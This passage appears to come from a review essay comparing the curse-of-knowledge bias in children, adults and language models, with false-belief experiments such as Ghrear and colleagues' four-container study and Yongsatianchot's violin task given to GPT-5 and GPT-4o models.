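### Do false-belief tasks measure the bias in children?

In the standard false-belief task, the child knows where the object is, but doesn't need this information to see that the character is wrong. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) withheld it in half of the stories they told to 230 children aged three to six. Each story had four containers, and someone moved Sally's ball while she was away. The children either learned which container the ball was in or heard the researcher say "we don't know where he hid it".

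Three-year-olds had an estimated 26% chance of giving the right answer when they knew the location and 58% when they didn't. Older children scored between 50% and 60% either way. When children who knew the location answered wrongly, they named that location 80% of the time, far more often than if they had been guessing among the three wrong containers.

Ghrear and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds can reason about false beliefs when their own knowledge doesn't interfere. But the easier version of the task also removes the main competing answer, so a child who isn't thinking about Sally's beliefs might name the purple container because it is the only one the story definitely links to the ball. The filtered stories for language models have the same weakness, and Ghrear and colleagues' study had no true-belief control to detect it.

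Earlier attempts to hide the location from children gave mixed results. Children aged two and a half passed Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon's version after some practice questions, while four-year-olds found Call and Tomasello's version as hard as the standard task. The bias probably contributes to young children's failures, but these experiments don't show that it accounts for all of them.

### Two explanations of the human bias

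One explanation is a failure of inhibition. People know that Vicki did not see the move, but they cannot fully suppress what they know about the violin, so that knowledge influences their answer. Jung and colleagues proposed the same explanation for language models.

The other explanation, fluency misattribution, is that people mistake the ease with which a fact comes to mind for a sign that it is obvious to everyone. A fact comes to mind easily if it is familiar or fits with what a person already knows. In experiments that Ghrear and colleagues describe, children learned the answers to factual questions and estimated how many of their peers would know them. They overestimated this number only when the answers were familiar. If the bias came only from difficulty suppressing a learned fact, unfamiliar answers should have caused it too.

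That argument is not decisive, because an unfamiliar answer may leave a weaker memory that is easier to suppress. The two explanations are also compatible. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein expect several processes to combine and their importance to change with age.

Applying the second explanation to a language model requires a measure of ease. One possibility is the probability that the model gives to the words of a fact before it reads them, which is high for familiar or expected facts. The explanations would then lead to these predictions:

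| Test | Failure to inhibit | Mistaking ease for common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the hidden fact | Leaks disappear | Leaks disappear |
| Replace an expected fact with a surprising one that is just as prominent | Little change | Fewer leaks |
| Ask directly whether the character knows the fact | The answer can be right even if the model leaks the fact later | The model tends to say that the character knows |
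| Weaken the model's internal representation of reality | Fewer leaks | No clear prediction |

The filtering experiments match the first row but can't distinguish between the explanations. The third row is more useful because, in Zhang's role-play scenes, most models correctly judged that a character had not heard or understood a remark, then had her repeat it. A model that mistook the remark for common knowledge should have got that judgement wrong too. The facts were also arbitrary, such as a glove being in a church, so they had no obvious familiarity to make them seem widely known.

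Zhu and colleagues' result fits the last row, because Mistral answered more false-belief questions correctly after the researchers weakened its representation of reality. The exam study by Li and colleagues gives less support to the ease explanation, since models rated the questions they got wrong as only slightly harder than those they got right. However, whether a model gets a question right is a rough measure of how easily the answer comes to it.

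Leaks in stories therefore look more like a failure to inhibit. This pattern of answers doesn't establish that a model has anything like a person's inhibitory control, because a tendency to answer with whatever relevant fact is in the input would produce much the same results. Swapping an expected fact for a surprising one would test the ease explanation most directly, but none of the model experiments described so far does this.

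### Giving the violin task to language models

In a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave Birch and Bloom's task to three OpenAI models. He described the scene in text and asked for the same four percentages, varying the names, colours and object. He collected 90 replies for each version of the story from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and each of three reasoning settings of GPT-5. The table shows the average rating for the blue container, where the character believes the object is.

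| Respondent | Exact location unknown | Exact location known |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 71% | 59% if red; no significant change if purple |
| GPT-5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | about 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% to 35% across all versions | 12% to 35% across all versions |

GPT-5 gave almost no weight to the red container even when it had information that the object was there, so it showed no curse of knowledge at any reasoning setting. The result was similar with images of the scene.

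GPT-4o showed the opposite of the human bias, doing better when it knew the exact location. When it didn't know, 70% of its replies answered as if the question were where the violin might be now. This is still a leak, because a character who avoids the blue container is acting on the knowledge that the violin has moved. The comparison between versions doesn't capture this leak because it measures only the effect of knowing the exact location. Samuel makes a similar distinction for people, who always know that the ball has moved even when they don't know where.

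When GPT-4o did know the exact location, it either answered fully correctly or put 100% on whichever container stood in the blue one's old place. It seems to have assumed that the character remembered a position in the room instead of a particular container. GPT-4o made this error and chose the red container even when the violin was in the purple one, so choosing red when the violin is there may not be a leak, even though it looks like one.

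The curse of knowledge also accounts for less than half of the difference between GPT-5 and people. People who didn't know the exact location gave the blue container 71%, 29 points below GPT-5. Knowing the location lowered the rating by a further 12 points in the original experiment but had no reliable effect in the later ones. People may doubt that Vicki will trust the colour after the containers have moved, or they may hesitate to answer 100%.

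### Has GPT-5 learned the answer from the original study?

Birch and Bloom published their experiment in 2007, and the model version follows their story closely. GPT-5's training data could have included the original experiment, along with many simpler false-belief tasks. Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would respond, and between 46% and 62% of GPT-5's reasoning texts for this question mentioned research findings.

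Those texts suggest that GPT-5 recognised the kind of task more than this particular experiment. It cited studies in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, figures that Yongsatianchot says usually come from tasks with two containers. It predicted 80% to 85% for the blue container, and if it had been drawing on Birch and Bloom's results, it should have come closer to the 59% to 71% they found.

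A model could get a perfect score here just by knowing the general form of a false-belief task. The blue container is the right answer in all three versions, so model B from the first section, which always names the original location, would also give that container 100% and show no bias. A version in which Vicki watches the move through a window would test whether GPT-5 does the same. If GPT-5 then gave 100% to the new container, a fixed habit of naming the original location could not explain its answers.

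GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse than GPT-5, even though their training data probably also included many false-belief tasks, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Unlike them, GPT-5 reasons before it answers. It also answered most of the newly altered stories correctly in the study by de Haan and colleagues, including several in which the standard answer was wrong. It is therefore unlikely to be relying entirely on a memorised answer, but the violin task can't show how much memorisation contributed to its perfect score.

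### Four marks of the human bias

Adults' errors are graded, which is one of several features of the human bias that a similar error in a model might lack. When participants knew that the violin was in the red container, their ratings for that container averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If everyone had answered 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would have been about 47 points, so many must have given intermediate ratings. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014), in *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias*, also used a continuous measure to detect the bias in adults.

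Only the violin task provides direct evidence of whether models' errors are partial, as human errors are, or all-or-nothing. GPT-5 made no errors. GPT-4o gave the blue container 77% on average, but its individual replies gave it either 100% or 0%, unlike the human pattern. GPT-4o-mini did spread its percentages, but it seemed to be answering where the object could be. Forced-choice tests can't settle the question because they make everyone's errors all-or-nothing, including those of adults in the Director Task.

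The second mark is plausibility, and the model evidence on it again comes from one task. If a model shared the human bias, knowing that the violin was in the plausible red container would affect its answers more than knowing that it was in the purple one. GPT-5 gave the same answer in both cases, and GPT-4o's rating for the blue container was about the same. GPT-4o did favour the red container when it made mistakes, but whether the violin was there made little difference, whereas the human effect depends on the combination of knowledge and plausibility. Later experiments put the human effect at about 5 points, so GPT-4o could have a bias of that size that is too small to detect among its much larger errors.

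The children's bias ran in only one direction, because their own ignorance did not make them underestimate what Percy knew. Whether the same is true of models remains largely untested. Ignorance errors do not settle the question, because a model that makes one has the fact itself.

An equivalent test would independently vary what the model knows and what the character knows. For example, a story could say that Percy has looked inside a box, but not what he saw, then ask whether Percy knows the contents. The violin task varies only the model's knowledge, while the character always has the same false belief. Ignorance errors show that a curse of knowledge can't be the only reason models misjudge what people know.

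The fourth point of comparison is the role of load and effort. Simplifying a false-belief task often helps young children, while warnings and payments don't remove the wider bias in adults. There is plenty of evidence on how models handle longer texts and more reasoning, but little of it isolates the effect of the hidden fact. GPT-5 showed no bias that extra effort could reduce, and o3-mini improved on false beliefs but made more errors on true ones.

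Reminders and instructions about what a character knows reduced leaks in SimpleToM and, for some models, in Zhang's role-play scenes, an effect with no clear human parallel. These results are hard to compare with the effects of warning people about the bias, because a warning about a general bias helps less than a reminder of what a particular person doesn't know. Giving people and models the same warning in the same task would be a fairer comparison.

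### Should the human term apply to models?

Li and colleagues, in their exam study, and Zhang, in the title of his role-play study, apply the term "curse of knowledge" to models. One argument for this usage is that the term describes an error without specifying its cause. Economists introduced it for better-informed people who misjudge what others will think, and psychologists use it although they still disagree about whether inhibition or fluency causes the error. A model makes the same kind of error when it has a character repeat a remark she couldn't hear. The term also suggests a useful experiment in which researchers change what the model knows and keep the character's knowledge the same.

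The argument against using the term "curse of knowledge" for models is that readers may assume models leak knowledge for the same reason people do. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching human answers and matching the computations behind them, and this distinction applies to errors as well as successes. If models leak because they follow the conventions of fiction, as Zhang suggests, the process differs from a person failing to suppress a memory. Many of the models' errors about users' beliefs also seem to come from a habit of correcting the user.

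A model could learn a human-like bias from text written by people who have it, as may have happened with the effect of the word "thinks". If models made graded errors that depend on plausibility, as people do, their errors would therefore resemble the human bias more closely but might still have a different cause.

Yongsatianchot applies the term strictly to the violin task and finds that GPT-5 doesn't have the bias. He regards this as a possible weakness, because a model that expects people to reason perfectly may predict their behaviour badly. In their introduction to the proceedings, Alon and colleagues note that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of how the mind works, whereas engineers treat it as a fault to correct. They say human biases can save time and foster trust, but suggest that AI systems may not need to copy these biases.

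The two aims don't have to conflict, since a model can avoid the bias in its own judgement and still expect it in other people. GPT-5 only partly did this. When it predicted people's answers to the violin task, it mentioned in 15% to 21% of its reasoning texts that participants' own knowledge might influence them. In 30% to 36%, it instead explained the errors by supposing the character would confuse the containers' positions.
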